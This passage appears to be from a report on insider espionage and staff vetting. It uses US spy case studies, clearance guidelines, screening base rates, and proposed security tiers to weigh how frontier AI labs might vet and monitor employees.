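Foreign intelligence services recruited only 16 of the most recent group, and friends or relatives recruited another 11. About three-quarters of the group either volunteered or were recruited by someone they knew. Heuer's *The Insider Espionage Threat* reported the same share for cleared Americans arrested in the two decades up to the 1990s.

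Foreign recruiters still matter, and their recruits probably make up a larger share of undiscovered spies than of known ones. Volunteers are easier to catch because many of them telephone or walk into embassies that the FBI watches. Herbig and Wiskoff (2002), in *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001*, studied the first 150 cases and found that the authorities had intercepted a quarter of the spies before they passed anything on. All but one of the spies recruited by a foreign service succeeded in passing information.

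Even among recent spies born in the United States, 19 of 44 had foreign ties. But part of the rise in such ties since 1990 comes from the database now including more people convicted as unregistered foreign agents or for breaking export laws, cases that involve another country almost by definition. Neither study compared the spies with loyal colleagues who had the same access, so these figures, like the criminal cases, can't show whether a foreign tie raises the risk.

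### When the intention forms

Neither study counts how many people decided to spy only after they were cleared. The nearest figure comes from another PERSEREC study, *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019), which examined 83 people convicted of taking Defense Department material. In 74 cases (89%), it found no evidence that the person had chosen the job or career in order to steal. Some of the other nine may not have done so either, because that category included people who turned down promotions to keep their access.

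Not all of the 74 held clearances, and public sources might not reveal what a well-trained agent originally planned. Still, Herbig and Wiskoff also concluded that very few people apply for a clearance intending to spy, and Charney (2014) judges in *The Psychology of Espionage* that people more commonly turn to spying later, when their circumstances change.

Spying often followed a personal or professional setback. In 20 of the 83 cases, a setback at work, such as a demotion or a revoked clearance, contributed to the decision to spy. Herbig and Wiskoff found that 41 of their 150 spies had recently been through a personal upheaval such as a divorce or a death in the family, though they note that most people have some such trouble in any given eight months. Heuer argues that serious betrayal requires an opportunity, a motive, a way to overcome inhibitions, and a trigger. An employer can check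 an applicant for some of the motives, but the trigger may not occur until years after the check.

The exceptions can be very damaging. In 1984 Marta Velazquez, a graduate student working for Cuban intelligence, recruited her fellow student Ana Montes. The two secretly travelled to Cuba the next year for training, which included practice at passing polygraph tests. Montes then joined the Defense Intelligence Agency, whose vetting did not stop this candidate placement. She became the agency's top official on Cuba and reported to the Cubans for 17 years.

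### What a US clearance examines

An applicant for a US clearance fills in a long questionnaire about past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign travel, debts, drug use and any police record. Investigators compare the answers with official records and, for higher clearances, interview people who know the applicant. An official called an adjudicator then decides whether to grant the clearance, using the 13 guidelines in the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017). The directive, known as SEAD 4, took effect that June and replaced standards that the Department of Energy dates to 1997.

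| Area | Guidelines | Examples of a concern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loyalty and foreign ties | Allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference, outside activities | A relative abroad whom a government could threaten, or a large foreign investment |
| Money | Financial considerations | Unpaid debts, or wealth with no visible source |
| Conduct | Personal conduct, criminal conduct, sexual behaviour | Lying on the questionnaire, or a secret that invites blackmail |
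| Health and substance use | Alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions | Drinking that impairs judgement |
| Handling of information | Protected information, use of information technology | Taking restricted files home |

Adjudicators weigh these concerns against the rest of the person's life, which the directive calls the whole-person concept. They consider how serious and recent the conduct was, the person's age at the time, and whether someone could use it to pressure them. A parent overseas does not automatically disqualify an applicant. Adjudicators consider which country the parent lives in, what the parent does there, and whether the applicant has deep, long-standing ties to the United States. If doubt remains, they decide against the applicant. Separate directives, listed on the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Security Executive Agent* page, cover polygraphs, the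 contacts and events that clearance holders must report, and public social media.

Of the 150 spies Herbig and Wiskoff studied, 80% had at least one problem of this kind, as defined by an earlier version of the guidelines. The researchers recorded foreign attachments in 44% of cases, debts that made the person willing to sell secrets in 39%, and heavy drinking and illegal drug use in 27% each. They warned that none of this can predict espionage, because many loyal people drink too much or owe money.

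Jaros and colleagues found that all 83 of their offenders matched at least one guideline, but taking protected material is itself a breach of the guideline on protecting it. The guidelines were much worse at giving advance warning. Money was the most common motive, yet only 21 offenders showed any of the financial problems that adjudicators look for. The researchers concluded that the usual cause was greed, which a credit report doesn't measure, rather than debt.

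### Why governments added continuous vetting

At least six of the spies Herbig and Wiskoff studied gained or kept a clearance while they were already spying. James Clark had been working with an East German spy ring for ten years when he lied about his radical past on a clearance application in 1986. He received a Secret clearance, and the Army reaffirmed it in 1992. James Hall, an Army warrant officer, passed two reinvestigations while selling documents to the Soviet Union and East Germany, despite living lavishly and telling conflicting stories about where his money came from.

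At the time, the government reinvestigated people with the highest clearances about every five years and others every ten or fifteen. In 32 of the 79 cases that Jaros and colleagues could date, two years or less passed between the first theft and the arrest, so all of it could happen between two reviews.

Herbig and Wiskoff argued in 2002 that people who had held positions of trust for years did the most damage, and that the government was spending too little of its effort on them and too much on new applicants. They described a planned system that would automatically check criminal, credit and travel records and start a full investigation whenever something worrying appeared.

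Political pressure for continuous vetting grew after September 2013, when Aaron Alexis, a Navy contractor with a Secret clearance, killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard. Police had arrested him over a gunshot in 2010, after he received his clearance, and weeks before the attack he had told other officers that he was hearing voices. He kept his clearance after both events. By October 2021 the Defense Department had enrolled its entire cleared workforce, about 3.6 million people, in continuous vetting.

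Automated checks find events that leave a record, such as an arrest or a bankruptcy, but not a grudge or a love affair. Benjamin Bishop, the contractor in Hawaii who gave secrets to a Chinese girlfriend, had to disclose his foreign contacts and listed her under a masculine version of her name.

Colleagues sometimes notice warning signs that database checks can't detect. In 32 of the 83 theft cases, somebody saw worrying behaviour before the arrest, and in 23 of those somebody reported it. But some people prefer not to look into what they see. Jeffrey Carney, an Air Force sergeant who spied for East Germany, recalled that people twice walked in on him photographing secret documents, apologised for disturbing him, and left.

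### Five spies among 5,000 employees

Even a fairly accurate check produces mostly false alarms when spies are rare. If a lab of 5,000 employees includes five spies, a check that flags 80% of spies and 5% of everyone else would flag four spies and about 250 innocent people. Under 2% of those flagged would be spies.

The check still has some value, because a flagged employee is about 16 times as likely to be a spy as an employee picked at random. But the random employee's chance is only one in 1,000, so the flagged employee's chance is still only about 16 in 1,000.

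In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council worked through the same problem for the polygraph, which records breathing, pulse and sweating while a person answers questions. Its example had ten spies among 10,000 employees, again one in 1,000. The examiner can set the test to catch most spies or to spare most innocent people.

| Check | Spies flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of those flagged who are spies |
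| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lab example, 5,000 staff | 4 of 5 | 250 | 1.6% |
| Polygraph set to catch most spies, 10,000 staff | 8 of 10 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Polygraph set to spare the innocent, 10,000 staff | 2 of 10 | 39 | 4.9% |

The stricter setting produces far fewer false alarms, but eight of the ten spies pass and may then be trusted more than before. Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who sold the names of American agents to Moscow, passed two polygraph tests while he was spying. The council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to rely on for screening federal employees.

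The share of flagged employees who are spies depends heavily on how many spies a lab has, which nobody knows. The number of known American spies active in one year peaked at 35 in 1985, when the Defense Department had 4.3 million clearance holders, or roughly one spy for every 120,000 clearance holders. At that rate, only about one in 7,700 flagged employees would be a spy. The true rate must have been higher, because some spies were never found, and a leading AI lab may attract more attention than an average military base. Jacob Coxon's estimate for Chinese spies in the labs implies a rate of at least one employee in 4,300. At the low end of that estimate, under 0.4% of flagged employees would be spies.

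The 5% false-alarm rate may also be too low for an AI lab. Suppose the check flags everyone with a foreign attachment, which 44% of the spies Herbig and Wiskoff studied had, and half of the lab's staff have relatives or close contacts abroad. The check would then flag about two spies and 2,500 innocent people. Picking the same number of staff at random would find slightly more spies on average.

### What a flag is good for

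These figures are a strong argument against dismissing people because a check flagged them, but a much weaker one against checking at all, because a lab can respond to a flag by looking more closely. If reviewing one employee's access logs takes ten hours, reviewing all 254 people takes one investigator about 15 months, and a leading lab can easily afford that salary.

A second check improves the odds considerably if its errors are independent of the first one's. Suppose each new check is as accurate as the first, and the lab applies it only to people whom every earlier check has flagged:

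| After | Spies still flagged | Innocent people still flagged | Share who are spies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One check | 4 | 250 | 1.6% |
| Two checks | 3.2 | 12.5 | 20% |
| Three checks | 2.6 | 0.6 | 80% |

The price is that more spies slip through. After three checks the lab has missed about half of them.

It is also hard to make the two checks independent. If both ask about debts and foreign relatives, they tend to flag the same innocent people. If half of the 250 also fail the second check, the share of spies among those still flagged rises only to 2.5%. It makes more sense to follow a background check with a different kind of evidence, such as whether the person has been opening files their job doesn't require.

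Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer selling secrets to Russia, did not pass a routine polygraph in October 1995. The result didn't prove he was a spy, but it gave the agency a reason to investigate his travel and finances. The authorities arrested him 13 months later.

Base rates are less of a problem for identity checks than for checks meant to catch spies, because impostors are much more common among applicants for remote jobs than spies are among employees. As a hypothetical example, suppose ten in 1,000 applicants are using someone else's name, and an identity check catches nine of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Almost half of the people it flags would be impostors. An honest applicant who is flagged can also clear up the mistake quickly by showing a passport in person.

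Vetting may deter people as well. A state that expects close scrutiny might not send a candidate, and an employee who knows that the company reviews finances might turn down a bribe. Nobody has a good way to count the people it deters. Vetting did not deter Glenn Shriver, an American whom Chinese intelligence officers paid $70,000 while he sought US government jobs. He got as far as the CIA's final security interviews, where he lied about the payments. He didn't get the job, and in 2011 a court sentenced him to four years in prison. It isn't clear whether the interviews or some other source exposed him.

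Fear of a background check can also lead someone to spy. Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer at the defence company Northrop, was deep in debt after his marriage failed. In 1984 he worried that he would lose his clearance and his job if his upcoming reinvestigation uncovered the debts, so he tried to sell stealth aircraft documents to the Soviet Union, but the buyers were FBI agents. A lab that wants employees to admit to money trouble needs to offer them something better than dismissal.

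### The theft of the clearance files

Vetting also creates a collection of secrets about the people who passed. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which then handled most US background investigations, disclosed that hackers had stolen investigation records on 21.5 million people. About 19.7 million of them had applied for an investigation, and most of the rest were applicants' spouses or partners. The hackers also took 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. They got into the agency's network with a contractor's login.

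American officials blamed China, whose government denied responsibility and said it had arrested criminal hackers. Whoever holds the files has a list of people with government access, along with their debts, past drug use, foreign relatives and, in many cases, notes on their marriages. A recruiter planning bribery or extortion would otherwise have to gather this information one person at a time. The fingerprints are a lasting problem because an intelligence officer travelling under a false name can't change them.

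A lab that asks its researchers the same questions will build a smaller version of the same file, covering the people a state would most like to recruit. The damage from a breach depends on what the lab keeps. It could, for example, record that an employee passed and delete the bank statements. But continuous vetting requires keeping some information from earlier checks to compare with new results.

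### How well the record fits AI researchers

Jaros and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to private companies. PERSEREC's espionage database covers only American citizens, while AI labs employ many people from other countries. It would exclude Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, and would exclude Abdulrahman Alfozan even if a court convicted him of spying. More than half of the spies who began after 1990 were 40 or older, and most researchers at a frontier lab are probably younger than that.

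Pay is the most striking difference. Of the 50 recent spies for whom Herbig had payment information, 34 received nothing and none received as much as $1 million. Alfozan's equity grant alone was worth $2.2 million, so the sums that tempted an indebted sergeant would mean little to someone in that position. Unvested shares also give an employee a good reason to avoid being fired.

Wealthy researchers may still be tempted to sell secrets. Ames first sold secrets to pay off his debts, but he later said that the money had mattered because "it said Rick Ames was not a failure". People can feel like failures at any salary, and a researcher with $2 million may work beside someone with $50 million. Shares in a single company can also collapse in value, possibly just after their owner has borrowed against them. No study has measured whether large shareholdings make employees more or less likely to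 betray their employer, so a lab shouldn't count its pay packages as a security measure.

Financial checks are less useful when employees are wealthy. In a government office, a clerk who suddenly pays cash for a house gives investigators a reason to ask where the money came from. At a lab where hundreds of employees have just sold shares, the same purchase would not stand out, and a bribe could easily go unnoticed among the proceeds.

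A state might do better to offer status or a cause. The wish to have their talents noticed and rewarded helped motivate two of the 68 spies in Herbig's earliest group and 18 of the 67 in the latest. Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, gave secrets to a businessman who paid for his gambling trips and promised him a partnership in a new defence consulting firm. Bergersen thought the information was going to Taiwan, but it went to China. An offer to run a laboratory might appeal even to an AI researcher who would be insulted by a bribe.

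The finding that people usually turn to spying after they are hired seems likely to carry over best to AI labs, because it depends on ordinary changes in people's lives and not on government pay scales. The difficulty of controlling what people remember seems likely to carry over just as well. Of the 62 people in Herbig's database who held no clearance when they began spying, ten relied on their memory of secrets from a job they had already left. One of them, Robert Hoffman, retired from the Navy in 2011, so checks on current employees would not have covered him. Within about a year he had written out details of how to track American submarines for a man he believed to be Russian.

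## Security standards and how duties rise with access

Once a lab has worked out which employees a state would value most, it must decide what to require of them. The most detailed public guide is the set of insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) in the 2026 RAND study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. Each level corresponds to the attacker of the same grade on the OC scale and includes everything in the levels below it.

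The levels apply to insights rather than to companies or people. They describe what it would probably take to protect a given technique from a given attacker, and the lab decides whether the technique is worth that effort. A lab might protect its weights at level 4 and most of its techniques at level 2. An employee's duties then depend on the most sensitive thing they can access.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main new requirements for staff |
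| --- | --- | --- |
| ISL2 | Professional opportunists | Security training, a formal exit procedure, protected ways to report concerns |
| ISL3 | Crime syndicates and lone insiders | Screening of new hires in relevant roles, behaviour monitoring, spot checks |
| ISL4 | Most standard operations by capable states | Travel approval, relationship reporting, fixed remote-work sites, compulsory leave |
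| ISL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Government clearance or an equivalent, no remote work, possibly housing on site |

ISL1 adds little for staff beyond a confidentiality agreement that explicitly covers insights.

### ISL2: training and departures

At ISL2, the lab warns everyone with access to insights that adversaries may want them, and teaches staff how to protect them online and in conversation. This training is meant to prevent unwitting disclosure, but the evidence that it works is thin. The hospital trial of phishing lessons found little benefit, and nobody seems to have tested whether training makes researchers more careful at a conference dinner.

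The exit procedure has better evidence behind it. The lab promptly cancels a leaver's logins and badges, recovers devices, confirms that no company data remain in personal accounts, and reminds the person what they must still keep secret. Intelligence Community News' *Closing Insider Threat Gaps* describes what happened when Opexus, a company with access to US federal databases, dismissed two brothers. Minutes into the meeting, one of them used an account that still worked to delete an estimated 33 to 96 databases, and he allegedly copied about 1,800 files to a USB drive. One such case is enough to justify cutting access before the meeting starts, because doing so takes almost no effort. A leaver's word that they have deleted everything is much less reliable, as Google found with Linwei Ding.

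ISL2 also requires a way for staff to report security concerns, including abuses by insiders, without reprisal. In past thefts from the Defense Department, colleagues often had something to report. The requirement covers only security concerns, but an employee who thinks the lab is hiding a dangerous result also needs protection, and the monitoring at higher levels makes that protection harder to provide.

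### ISL3: screening and monitoring

ISL3 is the first level that should stop an insider acting alone. At this level, the lab runs background checks on new hires in relevant roles, such as security staff and researchers who handle many insights. These checks can expose a false identity or an undisclosed tie, but they can't detect an intention formed years later.

Behaviour monitoring is the main answer to that problem. Software learns how each person normally uses the lab's systems and alerts the security team to a change, such as a jump in the number of files opened. It works best against a thief who takes everything in a week. Ding copied 1,255 documents over 346 days, an average of fewer than four a day, and that might never have looked like a jump. Software that learned his habits during those months could have treated the theft as normal. Fixed rules, such as an alert for any upload to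 a personal account, avoid this weakness, though Google's software of that kind still missed him. As with any check for rare spies, an alert should lead to a review rather than a punishment.

Security staff also spot-check desks, devices and documents. ISL3 bans personal computers from AI research and allows USB drives only as a monitored exception.

### ISL4: rules that reach into private life

ISL4 should stop most ordinary operations by capable states, and many of its rules follow employees out of the office.

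| Measure | What it guards against | Support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval for trips abroad | Device searches, and approaches far from the lab's help | Reported incidents, but no test of the rule |
| Reporting of relationships that could bring a conflict of interest or coercion | Seduction and extortion | Past spy cases, though some of those spies lied |
| Remote work only from a few approved office sites | Strangers reading screens, tampering with devices | The 2016 screen-reading experiment at other companies |
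| Compulsory leave and job rotation | Misconduct that needs one person's constant attention | Judgement |
| Review of papers, blog posts and social media | Accidental disclosure | Judgement |
| Searches on leaving secure areas, and no personal devices inside | Phones, drives and printouts | Prosecutors' claim that engineers photographed screens to send secrets to Iran |

Compulsory leave works by making somebody else do the job for a while. If an engineer has been approving their own exports, the stand-in may notice.

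A rule that staff must report relationships depends on their honesty, and someone like Benjamin Bishop can disguise a partner's name. The rule will therefore miss many people who have already decided to betray the lab. It is more useful to honest employees who have begun to wonder about a new partner, because it gives them somewhere to raise the question.

The most intrusive measure is a surveillance programme for staff who handle critical insights. It combines records of building entry, travel to high-risk places, unusual meetings, and the content and metadata of communications. The lab also uses canary traps, giving different people slightly different versions of a secret document so that a leaked copy helps identify its source.

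These systems may not distinguish a whistleblower from a spy. An employee gathering evidence that the lab has misled a regulator will open unusual files and meet outsiders, and a canary trap works just as well against someone who gives a document to a journalist. The lab could let staff raise concerns through an outside lawyer whose messages the security team can't read, and require someone independent of management to approve any investigation of a person who has done so. A spy might file a complaint to get this protection, so the protection should affect who approves an investigation but never rule one out. There is no measure of how many people such surveillance would deter from speaking up or how many spies it would catch.

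Canary traps can mislead honest staff as well, since a researcher may build on a training recipe that the security team has altered.

### ISL5: cleared staff

At ISL4 the lab relies mainly on compartments to contain an agent it has hired by mistake. ISL5 adds a more direct defence by allowing only people cleared by one country's government, or vetted to an equivalent standard, to work with the most sensitive insights. The lab also doesn't routinely share these insights with foreign nationals. A lab can't simply order clearances for its staff. The American process, as RAND describes it, begins with a conditional job offer and sponsorship for the clearance. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach the highest level, which would address personnel security among other needs. Clearance is also far from perfect, as the case of Ana Montes showed.

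Staff at this level can't do sensitive work remotely. Travel to high-risk places needs a security review and a senior manager's approval, and the lab may forbid it for some roles. The lab may also require staff to live on or beside the site, which limits unsupervised contact with outsiders and makes staff easier to protect.

On-site housing has the weakest support of any of these measures. It would put many valuable people at one address. It might also strain marriages and breed resentment, and problems like these have sometimes preceded spying.

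### The cost in speed

RAND's experts agreed that the higher levels would slow research but disagreed about whether the extra security was worth it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the problem with FrontierOrg, an invented company where a data researcher needs to know about another team's training recipe.

At ISL2 she asks her manager, who gets a summary from the other team's leader. At ISL3 each team has a codeword, and a researcher on the recipe team writes a summary that leaves out the techniques. The summary goes through a logged channel, and the system raises an alert because the two teams have never exchanged anything. At ISL4 two people must approve the transfer, and the copy carries a hidden mark that would identify her if it leaked. At ISL5 she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Administrators who can't see the technical content pass on her request, two researchers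 write the answer, a security officer reviews it, and the answer reaches her on removable media under a two-person rule.

If a researcher outside the recipe team sees only a summary of the recipe, a spy who controls her computer gets only that summary. But the researcher can't easily ask follow-up questions, and nobody outside the team is likely to spot a mistake in the recipe. If 500 researchers each lost one working day a month waiting for answers, the lab would lose about 5% of their time, equivalent to 25 full-time researchers.

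Some protections take much less staff time. If a second person must approve each export of model weights, and the lab makes 50 exports a week, at 15 minutes per approval the rule takes 12.5 hours a week across the whole company. A lab worried about speed could start with measures like this, which affect only a few dangerous actions, before it restricts everyday conversation.

### Checks that follow potential harm

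RAND bases its security levels on how capable an attacker each level should stop. Two other proposals set checks on employees according to what each person's access would allow them to do.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project, wants American labs to be able to protect themselves against the most capable states within six months of deciding to. Current best practice falls short of that, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The project's first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), places every job in one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5. Security chiefs at OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to it but don't necessarily endorse all of it. A separate document defines the levels in full.

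The other proposal comes from Just Security's July 2026 article *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. It concerns foreign employees and export rules, but its three tiers would work for any employee.

| | SL5 standard | Just Security |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary staff | Background questionnaire, confidentiality agreement, criminal-record checks and account audits | Check of status and government lists |
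| Staff with sensitive access | Reports of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs from SenL-3; interviews and notice of travel from SenL-4 | Review of travel, contacts, and business or financial ties |
| Staff who could move weights | Two-person rule, intensive monitoring, restrictions after leaving | Detailed questionnaire, continuous vetting, and criteria adapted from US clearances |

US agencies already base the vetting for a job on how much damage its holder could do, according to the *PV Basics Fact Sheet*. Seniority is a poor guide to that damage, since a chief marketing officer may know nothing that would help a rival train a model, while a junior help-desk worker who can reset a weights engineer's login effectively has the engineer's access. Thiergart and colleagues therefore count access to security-critical infrastructure as well as to models. Under their standard, a famous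 researcher at SenL-4 needs a continuous escort in rooms that hold protected systems, while a technician at SenL-5 does not. Cleaners and repair staff also need an escort, which would have hindered the false cleaners at Sumitomo Mitsui's London office.

The SL5 standard fits the principle badly in one respect. Even employees on the lowest tier complete a "Private SF-86", modelled on the long form for a US government clearance, and the lab rescreens them every 18 months, compared with every 13 months for the highest tier. In a lab with 4,500 people on the lowest tier and 50 on the highest, that means about 3,000 rescreenings a year for the lowest tier and 46 for the highest. The lab would do most of this work on people who could do little harm, and would build up a large file of private information worth stealing. Just Security's lighter check makes more sense for the lowest tier, provided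 the lab has limited what those employees can reach.

The proposals differ less over the top tier. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private vetting is inherently limited, because a lab can use only the sources that private firms may lawfully consult. They leave open whether it can ever be good enough without government help. Both schemes are based on judgement, and there is no evidence yet from a lab that has used either one.

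### Personal security duties and what the lab owes in return

A state can approach an employee through a private phone or a relative, or while the employee is on holiday, so some duties have to apply outside work. Staff are more likely to accept these duties if the lab takes on obligations of its own.

The least intrusive duties concern devices and accounts. Employees keep lab work on lab-managed devices. At ISL4 they may not store or share insights on personal phones, even in encrypted apps. The lab should provide hardware login keys for private accounts too, because attackers have already sent phishing emails to OpenAI employees' personal addresses. It can do this without reading anyone's email. Hardware keys have the best evidence of all the personal measures, from Google's and Cloudflare's experience.

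It seems reasonable to require most researchers only to notify the lab before they travel, and to require permission only from the few whose capture or coercion could lead directly to a major loss. With notice, the lab can lend the traveller an empty laptop, warn them about likely approaches and ask afterwards whether anything odd happened. Requiring permission would also let the lab stop someone from visiting a dying parent. The lab owes the few who need permission a quick decision, a reason for any refusal and a way to appeal. In a family emergency, it could let the person go and suspend their access during the trip.

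Employees' relatives have not agreed to the duties and risks that come with the job, but an employee can promise to report if somebody threatens a family member, or befriends one in a way that seems connected to the job. In return, the lab needs to provide someone who answers the phone at night, legal help, contacts with the police and money to move a family at short notice. If a lab has no plan to help vulnerable relatives, asking about them only produces a list of people who could be used to pressure its staff.

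Public profiles make targets easier to find. Staff can leave project names and security roles off LinkedIn and ask for a review before they publish on a sensitive subject. The review should be fast and deal only with technical secrets, or managers may use it to suppress criticism.

Reporting contacts is the most useful of these duties if people do it early, but fear could easily deter them. Fear of losing his clearance helped push Thomas Cavanagh into offering secrets for sale. If fear of losing access cut each employee's chance of reporting an approach from 20% to 5%, the chance that at least one of ten employees would report it would fall from 89% to 40%.

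So a lab should be slow to punish anyone for what they report about themselves in good faith. If it must suspend someone's access, it can keep paying them and find them other work. It can also ask for less personal information. The security team may need to know that an employee's new partner works for a foreign ministry, but not the details of the relationship. A small group outside the employee's chain of command should hold the records and delete what it no longer uses. No trial has tested these measures, though they follow fairly directly from the cases in which people hid their problems.

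### China's limits on its own AI staff

Chinese authorities have reportedly gone further than any of these proposals on travel. Top AI professionals at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now need official approval to go abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report from May 2026. Some AI engineers already had to report their travel plans, and in 2025 the authorities reportedly told leading founders and researchers to avoid the United States. China has held the passports of academics and state executives for years, but extending travel controls to private AI firms is new, according to Fortune's *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026).

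The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reported that China tightened its rules on September 15 by introducing exit bans for people it considers a danger to its "industrial or technological security". According to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), Bloomberg reported two weeks later that spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also need permission to travel abroad, even for short trips. 吳 (2026) explains in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* that the family rule is not a complete ban, and that it is unclear whether all the affected families face the same standard.

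Much of this comes from anonymous sources, and the industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to requests for comment in May. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* adds that companies are asking researchers to hand over their passports. The Straits Times mentions this practice only at state-owned enterprises, so The Next Web's claim is less certain.

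The Chinese authorities reportedly choose people by their importance to the country and not only by rank or employer, which resembles the principle that checks should increase with the harm a person could do. But an engineer at an American lab can escape a company travel rule by resigning, while a Chinese engineer might remain on a government list even after changing jobs. A state that decides whether someone's children may travel also gains leverage over that person, similar to the kind RAND's experts want labs to guard against.

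China's limits also seem intended to stop talented people from leaving. In Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said that American companies were offering the salaries of sports stars. He said China had done well at bringing researchers home, but those returns might now be "one way journeys". The limits may backfire, because engineers with global ambitions could emigrate earlier in their careers, before anyone considers them important. No public evidence shows whether the rules have prevented a leak. For a lab that recruits worldwide, the likely loss of applicants is a strong reason to require only a small group of staff to get approval for travel.

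### A sales employee

A salesperson who works only with released models can reveal customer names, prices and perhaps launch dates. That could hurt the company, but it wouldn't help a state build a model. An in-person identity check, a right-to-work check and a search of government lists should be enough.

At home, the employee uses a managed laptop and a hardware key, and reports anyone who seems unusually interested in research colleagues. They can travel without approval, taking a laptop that holds only sales material.

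The main risk with a sales employee is that their real access is wider than their job suggests. If the company's AI assistant will explain a training recipe to them, the lab should fix the assistant rather than investigate the entire sales team. If the employee starts giving customers private demonstrations of an unreleased model, they move up a tier and must complete the new checks before they get the new access. When they leave, the ISL2 exit procedure is enough.

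### A researcher who queries unreleased models

An unreleased model may be more capable than the public version and have fewer safeguards. Just Security points out that such a model can produce sensitive information on demand, so recording which files someone opened isn't enough. The lab should also log researchers' prompts and the model's responses, and limit who can read those logs, because they will contain half-formed ideas and possibly complaints about the company.

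The background check adds a review of regular travel to certain countries, continuing contacts there, and business or financial ties. Having parents abroad shouldn't decide the outcome by itself. The reviewer looks for ties that somebody could exploit, such as an undisclosed payment from a foreign company or a relative whom officials have begun to question. Laws on what a lab may ask vary from place to place.

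The researcher reports approaches from foreign governments and unusually generous offers from consultants, and discloses any second job. They give notice of foreign trips, take an empty laptop and don't query the model while away. Their conference talks get a quick review.

When the researcher changes projects, the lab removes the old permissions on the same day that it grants the new ones. Otherwise, privilege creep would soon make the tier meaningless. At ISL3, access systems make the change automatically from each compartment's list of authorised people. When the researcher leaves for a rival, the lab cannot remove what they remember, but it can give them a short written list of the subjects that remain secret. This helps an honest person who would otherwise have to guess in the next job interview. The list is sensitive, so it should name subjects and not methods.

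### An engineer who can move weights

This engineer could cause the largest single loss, and all three schemes apply their strictest checks to people with similar access. The lab collects a detailed questionnaire, verifies the answers by interviewing the engineer and people who know them, reviews the engineer's finances, and repeats the screening every 13 months or whenever monitoring raises a concern. Until the checks are complete, the engineer works only under compensating controls, such as an escort.

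Vetting will still miss some people, so the two-person rule matters more. Suppose 20 engineers can export weights and each has an independent 1% chance of working for a state. The chance that at least one does is about 18%, and the chance that at least two do is 1.7%. If every export needs two engineers, the state needs two recruits who can approve the same export. The benefit is smaller if a recruit can persuade a friend to help, or if the second engineer approves requests without reading them. The lab can rotate the pairs, as the US government's security controls suggest, and occasionally send a false request to see whether anyone refuses it.

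The rule also protects the engineer. Someone who threatens the engineer's family gains much less if the engineer can't move the weights alone, so the lab should make this restriction widely known.

Work on model weights takes place only in secure rooms, so the engineer can't do it from home. They report close relationships that could create a conflict of interest or expose them to coercion, and they get approval for foreign trips. The lab suspends their access while they are abroad, which makes little difference because they couldn't use it there anyway. They must also take leave each year, so that a colleague can see how they have been doing the job.

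If monitoring raises a serious concern, the lab suspends the employee's access before asking questions, keeps them on full pay and doesn't tell colleagues why. Before interviewing anyone, the security team preserves the evidence and decides whether to call the authorities, to avoid repeating Twitter's mistake with Ali Alzabarah.

On the engineer's last day, the lab cancels their credentials before the final meeting and replaces any shared keys they knew. It also searches their activity over at least the past two years, far enough back to have caught Ding's earliest uploads. The SL5 standard adds restrictions on what they may do after leaving. If these keep an engineer from working in the field for a time, the lab should pay them for that period, because a former employee with rare knowledge, no income and a grievance is an especially attractive target for foreign recruiters. The lab can also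 keep a phone line open for former staff to report approaches.

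## What the labs do in practice

AI labs publish little about how they vet and monitor their staff, partly because a full account would help an attacker. Outsiders have to rely on company documents, what employees tell reporters, and intruders' descriptions of what they accessed.

### What staff learn about spies

OpenAI's training is the best known because the Wall Street Journal reported on it in October 2026, in an article that Mint also carried. In one scenario, a stranger with a child keeps turning up at a San Francisco playground where an OpenAI employee takes their child, makes small talk, and then asks about the employee's work. Some sessions also cover seduction, using the story of an American diplomat in Russia. Spies sent a blonde woman to his hotel room with champagne, and when he turned her away, they sent a red-haired woman and then a young man.

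Staff also learn in training not to wear the OpenAI logo outside the office and to use privacy screens on public transport. They are told to wipe whiteboards after use, in case a spy has recruited someone on the kitchen or cleaning staff. Anthropic and Google have given their employees similar warnings.

The people who described this training had little reason to invent a rule about whiteboards, so their account of what OpenAI teaches is probably accurate, but it doesn't show how many employees follow the rules. The rules look more useful than the stories, because a clean whiteboard reveals nothing even if nobody suspects the cleaner. The employee at the playground has to notice that a friendly parent is asking too much, and the phishing trials give little reason to expect that a warning alone will make that happen.

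### Screening and insider-risk teams

Three accounts from June 2024 describe the labs differently. According to a Financial Times report that Saxena summarised for Asia Financial, Google and OpenAI had tightened their screening of staff and applicants because they feared Chinese espionage. Some companies were buying screening from firms such as Strider Technologies, which collects data on how foreign agents target businesses and flags people for a closer look.

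The Washington Times (2024) reported the findings of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US federal agencies and had interviewed insiders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other labs. Its founders described staff working on laptops at the nearest Starbucks. They had also heard about a security official who wasn't worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the lab's own, though a thief could keep a stolen model secret. Gladstone didn't say which labs it meant, and the State Department, which had worked with it, said the assessment did not represent the government's views. Google DeepMind replied that it takes security seriously.

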